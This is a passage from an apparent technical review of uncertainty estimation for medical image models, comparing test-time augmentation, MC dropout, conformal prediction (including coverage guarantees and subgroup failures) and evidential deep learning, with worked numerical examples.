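The sampling is also looser than full Bayesian inference, which would favour values of β and e that lead to a plausible underlying image. Wang and colleagues instead draw from the same priors whatever the scan looks like. This hardly matters for the angle of a fetal brain, since every direction is equally likely, but it does matter for noise. The scan already contains noise, and subtracting a fresh random draw makes it noisier. The noise step therefore tests how the network would respond to a noisier scan.

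Ayhan and Berens (2018) had already used TTA to estimate uncertainty in classifying retinal photographs. Wang and colleagues describe this method as exploring the neighbourhood of a test image without a formal model of how the image arose. The acquisition model also covers this case, because a flip or a little noise should leave the diagnosis unchanged, so the class probabilities of the altered photographs can be compared directly. Ayhan and Berens called the result heteroscedastic aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data that varies between images.

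### Fetal brains and brain tumours

Wang and colleagues tested TTA on two segmentation tasks. The first dataset had MRI slices from 60 fetuses, with 40 for training, 4 for validation and 16 for testing. The second had 285 brain tumour studies from BraTS 2017, an earlier edition of the collection that Wong and colleagues used, with 50 for testing. MC dropout, at a rate of 0.5, had the same number of passes as TTA: 20 for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours. The average Dice scores of two of the networks, both trained with augmentation, were:

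| Task and network | One pass | MC dropout | TTA | TTA and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, U-Net | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Brain tumour, 3D U-Net | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.896 |

TTA raised the score by about 0.01, a small but statistically significant gain, while dropout barely changed it. Using more than about 20 versions for the fetal brains, or about 40 for the tumours, brought no further improvement.

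The uncertainty maps differed more than the scores. Dropout marked mainly the border of each outline and often gave low uncertainty to large wrong regions away from it. TTA highlighted more of these regions, and fewer of its low-uncertainty pixels were wrong. Wang and colleagues also divided the standard deviation of the outlined volume by its mean to get one uncertainty score for a whole brain or tumour. With TTA, this score rose more steeply as the Dice score fell. They supported these findings with plots and example scans but didn't report an error-detection AUC. Their results favour TTA over dropout, but they didn't compare either method with the entropy of one ordinary pass, which needs no extra computation.

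On retinal vessels, Maganti later obtained an error-detection AUC of 0.881 with six TTA versions and 0.722 with 30 dropout passes, but that network had dropout only near its output, which put dropout at a disadvantage. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Maganti and Gowda (2026) spread dropout over several layers and gave both methods the same number of passes on retinal vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps. TTA did better in all 24 comparisons, but by only 0.035 on average. When dropout had 50 passes against six for TTA, its variance scores nearly matched TTA on one retinal dataset (0.857 against 0.858) and beat it on the other (0.878 against 0.858), while TTA remained better on skin lesions and polyps. TTA also beat the score from a single ordinary pass in seven of nine settings, again by a small margin. A clinic that can run only a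 few passes would do better to use TTA than dropout, but it shouldn't expect much improvement over the ordinary probabilities.

### Which alterations are valid?

An altered image must have the same correct answer as the original and resemble an image that the clinic could receive. If the correct answer changes, the network should change its prediction too, so disagreement between the predictions doesn't indicate uncertainty. If the image is unrealistic, disagreement may only show that the network handles unrealistic images badly. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* also warns against augmentations that fall outside the target distribution.

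When a network checks a chest radiograph for pneumonia, a horizontal flip preserves the diagnosis but puts the heart on the wrong side, which is rare in real patients. If the label includes a side, such as fluid around the left lung, the flip makes it wrong. A vertical flip is worse because it turns the patient upside down and makes fluid appear to collect at the top of the chest. A rotation of a few degrees is reasonable, since patients lean. Slight blur resembles movement during the exposure, but stronger blur can erase a small nodule or the thin line that reveals a collapsed lung. Added noise resembles a lower X-ray exposure if it is no stronger than the noise in the clinic's own images.

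Choosing augmentations is harder for a CT scan paired with a radiation dose map, which gives the planned dose in gray (Gy) at each point of the body. A model might use the pair to predict side effects of radiotherapy to the neck. Mirroring both images creates a believable patient with the tumour on the other side, because the neck is roughly symmetrical, but mirroring only the CT would place the tumour's dose on healthy tissue. Small rotations must also apply to both. Rotating only the CT would imitate a patient who lay differently during treatment, which does happen, but it would also change the dose to each organ and perhaps the true risk of side effects.

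Blur and noise make physical sense for the CT but not for the dose map. Blurring the CT imitates a smoother reconstruction kernel, and adding noise imitates a scan at lower exposure. Planning software calculates the dose map, so there is no scanner noise to imitate. Blurring the map would flatten the steep drop in dose that planners create at the edge of the target to protect nearby organs. Changing the map's brightness is also wrong, because making it 10% brighter turns 70 Gy into 77 Gy, which is a different treatment. CT values also follow a fixed physical scale, with water at zero, so large brightness shifts are less plausible than in a photograph.

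*Uncertainty Modeling in Ultrasound Image Segmentation for Precise Fetal Biometric Measurements* (2024) chooses alterations that imitate real sources of variation. Changes in colour and saturation imitate different ultrasound machines, and changes in brightness, contrast, position and scale imitate different operators. The spread of the results then estimates whether another machine or operator would have led to a different measurement. It is less clear how many altered versions of an image a task needs, or how much of the uncertainty can be revealed by simply reflecting the image.

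### Is the disagreement aleatoric?

Wang and colleagues describe TTA as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, as do Ayhan and Berens. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that the random transformation acts on the input, so the spread of the predictions reflects uncertainty in the data. But the spread also depends on how the network responds to the transformation.

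Suppose a network predicts a relapse risk of 0.80 for a scan and 0.60 for its mirror image. A second network, built to average the first one's predictions for an image and its mirror image, gives 0.70 for both. The scan is as ambiguous as before, but flipping it no longer changes the prediction. The original disagreement therefore came from the first network, which had not learned that left and right should make no difference.

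Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) develop this point into a general argument in *ValUES*. Training with augmentation teaches a network to give the same answer to every version of a training image. If training succeeds perfectly, the mutual information across versions is zero for all training images. A positive value for a new image then shows that the image differs in some way from the training data. Adding the image to the training set and retraining would remove the disagreement, and uncertainty that more data can remove is epistemic. By this argument, the vote entropy of Wang and colleagues is also an epistemic measure, because it measures only disagreement. Hu and colleagues had proposed the epistemic reading in 2019, but according to Kahl and colleagues, neither side had tested its claim.

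Kahl and colleagues tested whether test-time augmentation (TTA) measures epistemic uncertainty. They trained networks on street scenes from a video game and checked whether uncertainty could pick out real street photographs, which the networks had never seen. An epistemic measure should be higher for the photographs. Mutual information across the TTA predictions separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93 or 0.94, depending on how they combined the pixel scores. A deep ensemble reached 0.91 or 0.90, and MC dropout only 0.46 or 0.51. On CT scans of lung nodules with a texture absent from training, TTA was weaker, at 0.59 or 0.67, but still closer to the ensemble (0.65 or 0.72) than to chance (0.5).

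The nodule scans also had outlines from four radiologists, whose disagreement served as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty. For TTA, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.38 with mutual information and 0.48 with the average entropy of the predictions for individual versions. The ensemble's correlations were almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.49. TTA's spread therefore behaved much like an ensemble's, and the entropy within each version was the better guide to ambiguity. The measures did not cleanly separate the two types of uncertainty, though, because both tracked the radiologists' disagreement to some extent.

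Maganti and Gowda also compared TTA and dropout on retinal photographs that two observers had labelled. If TTA measured ambiguity in the image and dropout measured gaps in what the network had learned, TTA should be clearly better at finding pixels on which the observers disagreed. The two performed almost equally, with an AUC of 0.817 for TTA and 0.813 for dropout. Within the disputed pixels, every method was close to chance at detecting errors. This is weak evidence against the methods, because errors were defined as differences from the first observer's labels, and an uncertainty score cannot show which observer is right.

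Wang and colleagues trained each of six networks with and without augmentation. In all six cases, TTA improved the Dice score less when training had included augmentation. For the fetal brain U-Net, the gain fell from 0.014 to 0.010. TTA therefore partly corrects a shortcoming that better training can reduce, although most of the gain remained.

Test-time augmentation can greatly reduce accuracy if a model was trained without augmentation. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four models on 28-by-28-pixel images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging predictions over 50 altered versions of each image reduced accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. One network's accuracy on bowel tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%, even though flipping a tissue image doesn't change the diagnosis. Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, whose stored averages came from unaltered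 images. Recalculating them from altered images reduced the same network's accuracy loss on blood cells from 7.2 to 1.3 percentage points with ten versions, but increased its loss on bowel tissue. Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because two models without it also lost 8 to 9 points on blood cells. The losses may be smaller at clinical resolution, since rotating such a small image by 15 degrees changes a large share of its pixels.

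The case that TTA measures aleatoric uncertainty is more convincing for alterations that destroy information. A flip keeps every detail, so an ideal network would give the same answer for the flipped image. Blur and noise remove details, and even an ideal network should become less certain when a nodule's edge disappears. If the added noise matches the scanner's, some of the spread in predictions reflects the limits of the scan, which more training data can't remove. Even then, TTA doesn't capture every source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) points out that it probably misses label noise, such as disagreement between the experts who marked the images.

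A developer can use this difference by recording the spread of predictions separately for each type of alteration. If the predictions vary widely under flips that should not change them, the model needs more training data or stronger training augmentation. If they vary widely under realistic scanner noise, the patient may need a better scan.

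## What does conformal prediction add, and what does it guarantee?

MC dropout and TTA give each patient an uncertainty score, but a developer still has to decide how low the score must be before a clinician can rely on the prediction. Conformal prediction uses patients with known outcomes to set such a limit. Its output is a set of labels, such as "relapse" alone or "relapse or no relapse". The developer chooses a target for coverage, which is the share of patients whose set contains the true label. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. It works with the outputs of any trained network and adds almost no computing time. Its main drawback is that it leaves fewer labelled patients for training.

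### From calibration scores to a set of labels

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, also known as inductive conformal prediction, which trains the network only once. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in these steps:

1. Divide the labelled patients into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network on the training set only.
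2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits image x badly. A common choice is one minus the predicted probability of the label, s(x, y) = 1 − p(y).
3. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration patients.
4. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.2 for a coverage of 80%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
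5. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set consists of all labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration patients have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. The network gave the true outcome of the patient with the lowest score a probability of 95%. It was wrong about the patients with scores of 0.60 and 0.80, because it gave their true outcomes probabilities of only 40% and 20%. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.

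A new patient has a predicted probability of 0.7 for relapse and 0.3 for no relapse. The score is therefore 0.3 for relapse and 0.7 for no relapse. Only relapse is within the threshold of 0.60, so the set contains that one label. At a target of 90%, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.80, and the set would contain both labels. At 95%, the threshold would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so every patient's set would have to contain both labels.

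The same scores also give each label a p-value:

p-value(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

Four calibration scores are at or above 0.3, so "relapse" has a p-value of 5/10 = 0.5. Only one is at or above 0.7, so "no relapse" has a p-value of 2/10 = 0.2. The prediction set includes each label whose p-value is greater than α, so at α = 0.2 it again contains only "relapse".

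Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, recommend reporting two summaries of the p-values. Credibility, here 0.5, is the largest p-value, and a low value means that no label fits the case well. Confidence, here 0.8, is one minus the second-largest p-value and equals the highest coverage at which the set still has a single label. Neither summary is the probability that the prediction is right, and conformal confidence is a different quantity from the patient's softmax confidence, which is 0.7.

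### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this condition. In the example, the score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It is within the threshold if it ranks in the first eight, which happens 80% of the time. In general, if no scores are tied,

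1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This argument holds even if the network is poor. If the scores were pure noise, each label would enter the set about 80% of the time, whatever the image. With two labels, 64% of patients would get both, 32% would get one and 4% would get none, and coverage would still be 80%. Readers therefore learn little about a model's usefulness from a report that it reached its target coverage, unless the report also gives the size of the sets.

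Calibrating on training patients breaks exchangeability, because the network fits those patients better than new ones and the threshold is therefore too low. *ToxLens* (2026), which predicts whether molecules are toxic, breaks it less obviously by using one held-out group of molecules to choose the final version of the network, rescale its probabilities and set the conformal threshold. Its developers therefore claim only "conformal-style" sets, without an exact guarantee. A clinical team with few patients has the same reason to reuse its validation set. Images from the same patient also resemble each other, so they should all go into the same data split, as in *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Improved Disease Classification in Medical Imaging* (2025).

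Shafer and Vovk stress that the coverage rate describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. Once a clinician sees a particular prediction set, a coverage rate of, say, 80% may no longer be a sensible probability that the set contains the true label. With two possible labels, a set containing both is certain to include the true one, whereas an empty set is certain to miss it. The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and coverage after calibrating on a small set can fall well below the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that with ten calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage was below 85% in 19% of calibrations.

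### Coverage for a patient, a class or a subgroup

Average coverage, which statisticians call marginal coverage, can hide complete failure in a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which the prediction set always contains the true label for 90% of people and never does for the other 10%, so average coverage is exactly 90%. Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage for every kind of patient, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions.

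Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) examined the problem in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, using experiments first published in 2023. They used HAM10K, which has images of seven skin conditions, and CAMELYON17, which has lymph node slides from five clinics. They cut the slides into small patches and classified these as tumour or normal tissue. They trained five networks on each dataset, with an accuracy of 77.8% for the skin lesions and 97.6% for the patches. For each network, they drew ten random calibration sets, with 500 images each for skin lesions and 1,000 for lymph nodes.

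On test images from the same source as the calibration images, average coverage matched the target in both datasets. Among the skin lesions, only ordinary moles (nevi) had coverage above the target. Coverage was too low for all six other classes, including melanoma, the most dangerous. The average still matched the target because moles are common and melanoma is rare. A dermatologist who relied on it would overestimate how often the prediction sets for melanomas included the correct diagnosis.

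When coverage differs between classes, average coverage also depends on how common each class is. Suppose coverage is 95% for benign lesions and 50% for malignant ones. In a clinic where 10% of lesions are malignant, average coverage is 90.5%. In a referral centre where 30% are malignant, it drops to 81.5%, even though the network and the images of each class are unchanged. When Mehrtens and colleagues resampled the lymph node patches to change the class frequencies, coverage no longer met its target. It also missed the target on patches from two clinics that had contributed no training data.

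Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from those two clinics restored coverage. This is practical in pathology, where one annotated slide can yield many labelled patches. For relapse prediction, each patient provides only one outcome, so 1,000 calibration cases would require 1,000 patients with completed follow-up.

If only the mix of patients changes, the developer can reweight the old calibration scores instead. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a calibration set with equal numbers of infants and adults for a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and each adult's score gets a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The method assumes that the developer knows these proportions and that the relationship between image and diagnosis hasn't changed. If a new scanner changes the appearance of every image, the weights can't be calculated from such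 simple proportions.

Calibrating separately for each class or subgroup guarantees the chosen average coverage within each one. To calibrate by class, the developer computes one threshold from the malignant calibration cases and another from the benign ones, then tests each label against its own threshold. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, adapted conformal sets for skin lesion photographs to equalise coverage across skin tones.

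This is difficult when a subgroup has few patients. With 12 high-risk patients in the calibration set, the threshold for 95% coverage is the score at position 13 × 0.95, rounded up to 13, but there are only 12 scores. The procedure can then reach 95% coverage only by including "high risk" in every patient's set. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a team that could collect enough calibration cases for every subgroup should use them to improve the classifier instead.

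More recent methods try to improve subgroup coverage without a separate calibration set for each group. On MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction met its overall target of 90% but fell short in several clinically important subgroups. Its method groups cases without using sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, partly because calibration on known groups becomes unstable when data are limited. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead aims for even coverage across levels of uncertainty, so that misses are not concentrated in difficult cases. These methods may reduce the imbalance, but they cannot guarantee coverage for each individual patient.

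### What can a set show when there are only two classes?

A set of three labels narrows the choice a great deal when there are a thousand possible labels, but when there are only two and the set contains both, the clinician learns only that neither could be ruled out. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.60, so a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.40. Every patient with a predicted relapse risk between 0.40 and 0.60 therefore gets both labels.

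A threshold below 0.5 instead gives an empty set to patients whose probabilities are close to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.25, a label needs a probability of at least 0.75, so a patient with a risk between 0.25 and 0.75 gets no label. This happens when the network is more accurate than the target coverage requires. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023), a ten-class network misclassified only 1.1% of handwritten digits. At a target coverage of 95%, its sets averaged 0.95 labels, so some must have been empty. In a two-class task with this score, an empty set has the same cause as a two-label set, a probability too close to 0.5, and doesn't indicate that the patient has neither condition. *ToxLens* avoids empty sets by substituting the more probable label.

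Mehrtens and colleagues show that the same coverage rate can describe very different results in a two-class task. A coverage of 90% could mean that 80% of patients get the correct single label, 10% get both labels and 10% get the wrong single label, or that 90% get both labels and 10% get the wrong one. The second case is extreme, because the model would have to be wrong every time it was most certain. Their skin lesion results suggest a more ordinary problem. When they grouped the seven conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained labels from both groups as the target coverage rose. Such a set doesn't help a dermatologist decide whether to remove the lesion.

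### Credibility is softmax confidence on another scale

Credibility gives each patient a number instead of a set, but with the score 1 − p(y) and one calibration set for all classes, it adds no information about which patients are more uncertain.

Let q again be the softmax confidence. The predicted label has a score of 1 − q and the other label has a score of q. A lower score can't have a smaller p-value, so the predicted label always has the largest p-value, or shares it:

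credibility = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above 1 − q) / (n + 1)

As q rises, 1 − q falls, and the number of calibration scores at or above it can only increase or stay the same. Credibility therefore never falls as softmax confidence rises. It puts patients in the same order, except that some patients with different softmax confidence become tied. Conformal confidence follows the same order, because the p-value of the other label can only fall or stay the same as q rises. The nine calibration scores give these results:

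| Softmax confidence | Credibility | Conformal confidence | Labels in the set at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The patients at 0.70 and 0.74 have the same credibility because no calibration score lies between 0.26 and 0.30. With nine calibration patients, credibility can take only eight values in this example. Ties can raise or lower the error-detection AUC slightly, since a tied pair counts as half right whether the original order was right or wrong. Any difference in AUC between credibility and softmax confidence from the same network must come from these ties.

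Credibility computed in this way also cannot show that a patient is unlike everyone in the calibration set. It is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals (1 + number of misclassified calibration patients)/(n + 1), or 0.3 in the example. If the network misclassifies a fifth of calibration patients, no new patient can have a credibility much below 0.2. A scan of the wrong body part would have very high credibility if the network gave it a relapse probability of 0.99.

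Shafer and Vovk point out that changing the score formula leaves conformal sets unchanged if it preserves the order of the scores. The negative logarithm of p(y) and the gap between the two probabilities therefore produce the same sets and credibility as 1 − p(y).

The score adds information only if it uses something other than the predicted probability. Shafer and Vovk demonstrate this with the sepal lengths of 24 labelled irises from two species. They wanted to identify another iris whose sepals were longer than any of these. They used full conformal prediction, an older version that recalculates all the scores with the new case included. When the score was the distance from each species' average, the p-values were 0.04 and 0.08. The method identified the correct species with 96% confidence but only 8% credibility, because the flower was unusual for both species. A score based on the nearest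 labelled flowers gave the same answer with 32% credibility, so the meaning of a credibility value depends on the score used.

When each class is calibrated separately, credibility also no longer depends on softmax confidence alone. A patient with a 70% predicted risk of relapse and another with a 70% predicted chance of no relapse can have different credibility. Mehrtens and colleagues used adaptive prediction sets (APS), whose score adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the label in question. With two classes, and without the random term that some versions include, the predicted label's score is its own probability, q. Credibility then falls as softmax confidence rises, so a clinic that referred patients with low credibility would refer those with the highest softmax confidence.

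### Can conformal output select reliable predictions?

Some studies report only the predictions whose conformal set contains a single label and refer the rest to a clinician. Others, including a comparison of all four families of methods on 271 head and neck cancer patients, apply a cutoff to credibility. Mehrtens and colleagues object to selecting single-label predictions because conformal prediction doesn't control their accuracy. These predictions are often more accurate than the rest, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's own confidence, which a developer could use directly.

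In a two-class task, simple arithmetic supports the objection. Two-label sets always contain the truth, so if there are no empty sets, every miss must fall on a patient with one label:

Selective risk = (1 − coverage) / retained fraction

At 90% coverage, the selective risk is 11% if 90% of patients get one label and 20% if half do. A clinician who took "90% coverage" to mean that 90% of the reported diagnoses were correct would be wrong in both cases. Mehrtens and colleagues found that one-label sets had coverage above the target for skin lesions, but they used seven classes, so larger sets could also miss the true label. With two classes and no empty sets, the coverage of one-label sets can't exceed the average across all sets.

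Credibility may still rank patients well despite this objection. When it is computed from the usual score with pooled calibration, a cutoff on credibility retains the same patients as some cutoff on softmax confidence. Good results with credibility in such a study therefore mostly show that the network's softmax confidence was informative.

For developers who want a guarantee on the predictions they report, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a selective classification procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates set out. It uses calibration patients to find a suitable cutoff on softmax confidence:

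1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate α among reported predictions, and a probability δ that the procedure may fail.
2. For a given cutoff, count the calibration patients who pass it, m, and the wrong predictions among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. This is the largest rate r at which k or fewer errors among m patients would still have a probability of at least δ.
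4. Begin with a strict cutoff that retains enough patients for a useful estimate, and lower it step by step for as long as the upper limit stays at or below α. Use the last cutoff that meets this condition.

No more than a share α of future reported predictions will then be wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration patients. The developer should fix the starting cutoff before seeing the errors, because choosing it afterwards would weaken the guarantee. The procedure still requires exchangeable patients, so the guarantee may not hold at a new hospital.

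The guarantee can require many calibration patients. Suppose 50 of them pass a cutoff and the network is wrong about two, an observed error rate of 4%. With δ = 0.1, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 10.3%, so the developer can't guarantee even 90% accuracy. If there are no errors, at least 22 patients must pass to support that guarantee.

Mehrtens and colleagues observed the same limit in their data. As they rejected more images, the accuracy they could guarantee rose, then fell because too few calibration images remained for a precise estimate. On the lymph node patches, they needed far more than 1,000 calibration images to gain anything from rejecting more than 40%. Telling a clinic that the data can't support a guarantee is still more useful than giving it a coverage figure that it might mistake for accuracy.

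### Dropout and TTA inside a conformal procedure

Conformal prediction can use the output of MC dropout or TTA. For classification, the developer replaces p(y) with the average probability over passes or altered images. The calibration patients and the new patients must go through the same steps, or their scores are not comparable. *ToxLens* uses the average of 30 dropout passes and marks molecules with two-label sets as uncertain. It reports the standard deviation across passes separately, because the conformal sets do not use it. With two classes, the credibility computed from such averages ranks patients in the same order as the averaged softmax confidence, apart from ties.

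For a numerical prediction, the spread itself can enter the score. Angelopoulos and Bates divide the error by an uncertainty estimate u(x), which can come from dropout passes or small changes to the input:

s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)| / u(x)

The prediction interval is ŷ(x) plus or minus the threshold times u(x). If a tumour has a predicted diameter of 23 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and calibration gives a threshold of 1.5, the interval runs from 18.5 to 27.5 mm. For a tumour with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the interval would extend only 1.5 mm on either side of the prediction.

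Conformal calibration addresses one of the main weaknesses of MC dropout, which is that its spread depends on the dropout rate. If a low rate makes every standard deviation half as large as it should be, the calibration scores and the threshold both double, so the intervals stay the same. Calibration can't help if the spread fails to grow for unusual patients, as in the small networks that Djupskås and colleagues tested, because a single threshold scales every interval by the same factor.

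Studies that use both dropout and conformal prediction find that the two broadly agree. In *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Improved Disease Classification in Medical Imaging*, images with higher dropout entropy had larger conformal sets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same tendency with 50 dropout passes, though conformal prediction often produced larger sets than expected from the entropy, which weakened the correlation. Some agreement is inevitable because both measures depend on class probabilities from the same network, so it is poor evidence that either one detects errors.

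It is less clear whether dropout makes the sets smaller. Bethell and colleagues combined dropout with regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), a version of APS that penalises large sets. Their algorithm stops the dropout passes for an image once the variance settles, which roughly halved the computing time compared with 1,000 passes. At a target coverage of 95% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, dropout reduced the average set from 4.35 to 4.11 labels, and the share of sets without the true label fell from 3.3% to 1.5%.

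A plain conformal procedure produced even smaller sets on CIFAR-10, averaging 3.53 labels, and missed the true label in 5.1% of cases, close to the 5% allowed. The dropout version's lower error rate therefore came partly from larger sets than the target required. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, the dropout version had fewer misses than the plain procedure with sets of about the same size. However, the published algorithm averages dropout passes only for new images, not for calibration images. The two groups of scores are therefore not exchangeable, so the usual coverage guarantee does not apply, even though coverage was good in these tests.

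Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, used 12 kinds of alteration and learned a weight for each. To preserve exchangeability, they learned the weights on 20% of the held-out images and calibrated on the rest. The sets became 10% smaller on average, and 14% smaller on artificially corrupted images, with no loss of coverage. At a 95% coverage target, the average set shrank from 5.64 to 4.89 labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 7.99 to 6.68 on a dataset covering 10,000 species. On the smallest dataset, which covers 200 kinds of birds and had 2,827 held-out images, it barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.57. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that the small number of held-out images may be the reason, since TTA helped more when more were available.

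None of the three datasets was medical, and the way TTA shrank the sets depends on having many classes. TTA corrected the top prediction for only 3% of the images whose sets became smaller. In most cases, it moved the true class up from far down the ranking, for example from 200th to 100th place, so the set needed fewer wrong labels to reach it. A model that predicts relapse or no relapse has only two classes, so TTA can shrink its sets only by moving patients' probabilities across the threshold.

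## Can a single deterministic network report its own uncertainty?

MC dropout and TTA need many forward passes per patient, and conformal prediction needs labelled patients held out from training. Deterministic methods are designed to avoid both requirements.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the network's raw outputs. In a network that predicts relapse, raw outputs of 0.85 and 0 give a relapse probability of 70%, and so do 100.85 and 100. Evidential deep learning also estimates how much evidence supports the 70%. Distance and density methods measure how far a patient is from the training patients in the network's internal features.

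### Evidence behind a probability

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replace the softmax function with one that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU. The output e(k) is the evidence for class k, and it works like a count of imaginary earlier cases. With K classes,

α(k) = e(k) + 1

S = Σ α(k), with the sum over all classes

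p(k) = α(k)/S

u = K/S

The numbers α(k) are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, it is a curve over all relapse risks from 0 to 1. Its average is p, and it becomes narrower as the total strength S grows. The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Three invented patients show how it behaves:

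| Evidence for relapse, no relapse | Average risk | Standard deviation of the risk | u | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 20, 20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.693 |

The second and third patients both have a predicted risk of 50%, but the network has hardly any evidence for the second and plenty of evenly split evidence for the third. A single softmax output can't distinguish the second patient's uncertainty, which is epistemic, from the third's, which is aleatoric.

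The third patient also shows why a cutoff on u is risky for selective prediction. A clinic that reported every prediction with u below 0.1 would report the patient with a 50% risk and refer the one with a 90% risk. To find likely errors, it should use the average probability, which ranks the patients in the opposite order.

### How the network learns to withhold evidence

No one labels training images with the right amount of evidence, so the loss has to produce it. For one case, with y(k) equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, Sensoy and colleagues use

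Σ [(y(k) − p(k))² + p(k)(1 − p(k))/(S + 1)] + λ KL(Dir(α̃) || Dir(1, …, 1))

The sum penalises wrong probabilities and a wide Dirichlet distribution. The KL term penalises distance from the flat distribution, which represents no evidence. It uses α̃, which is α with the evidence for the true class removed, so it penalises only evidence for the wrong classes. With two classes and an amount w of evidence for the wrong one, the KL divergence is log(1 + w) − w/(1 + w).

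For the patient with evidence (1, 1), the first part of the loss is 0.60 and the KL divergence is 0.19. For (20, 20), they are 0.51 and 2.09. Without the KL term, the network would therefore lower its loss by adding equal evidence for both classes when it cannot tell which is correct. The KL term's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, because a strong penalty at the start could push difficult cases to zero evidence before the network has learned to classify them.

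Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, for which every answer is wrong. Its predictions came much closer to maximum entropy than those of MC dropout or a deep ensemble. On digits, accuracy rose to 100% as they lowered the cutoff on u. But few clean digits are inherently ambiguous, so this test is weak evidence of how the method would handle tumours that look alike and have different outcomes.

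### Why the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of evidential losses it does not. The proof is short for a common version of the loss, which uses the logarithm of the true label's probability and the whole Dirichlet distribution:

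E[−log π(y)] + λ KL(Dir(α) || Dir(1, …, 1))

Here π is a set of class probabilities drawn from Dir(α), and y is the true label.

1. Among patients with image x, let η(k) be the true share with label k. Averaged over these patients, the first term is −Σ η(k) E[log π(k)].
2. Divide the loss by λ. If q is the density of Dir(α), the loss becomes E[log q(π) − Σ (η(k)/λ) log π(k)] plus a constant.
3. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η(k)/λ has the log density Σ (η(k)/λ) log π(k) plus a constant. The loss is therefore the KL divergence from Dir(α) to that distribution, plus a constant.

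The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same:

α(k) = 1 + η(k)/λ, so S = K + 1/λ

The number of training patients does not appear in this result. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, u is still K/(K + 1/λ), a value that the developer fixed by choosing λ. For patients with a true relapse risk of 70%, the ideal outputs are:

| λ | Dirichlet parameters | Predicted risk | u | Average entropy (aleatoric part) |
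|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7, 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 8, 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 71, 31 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The aleatoric part changes with λ too, although the patients' outcomes are equally unpredictable in every row.

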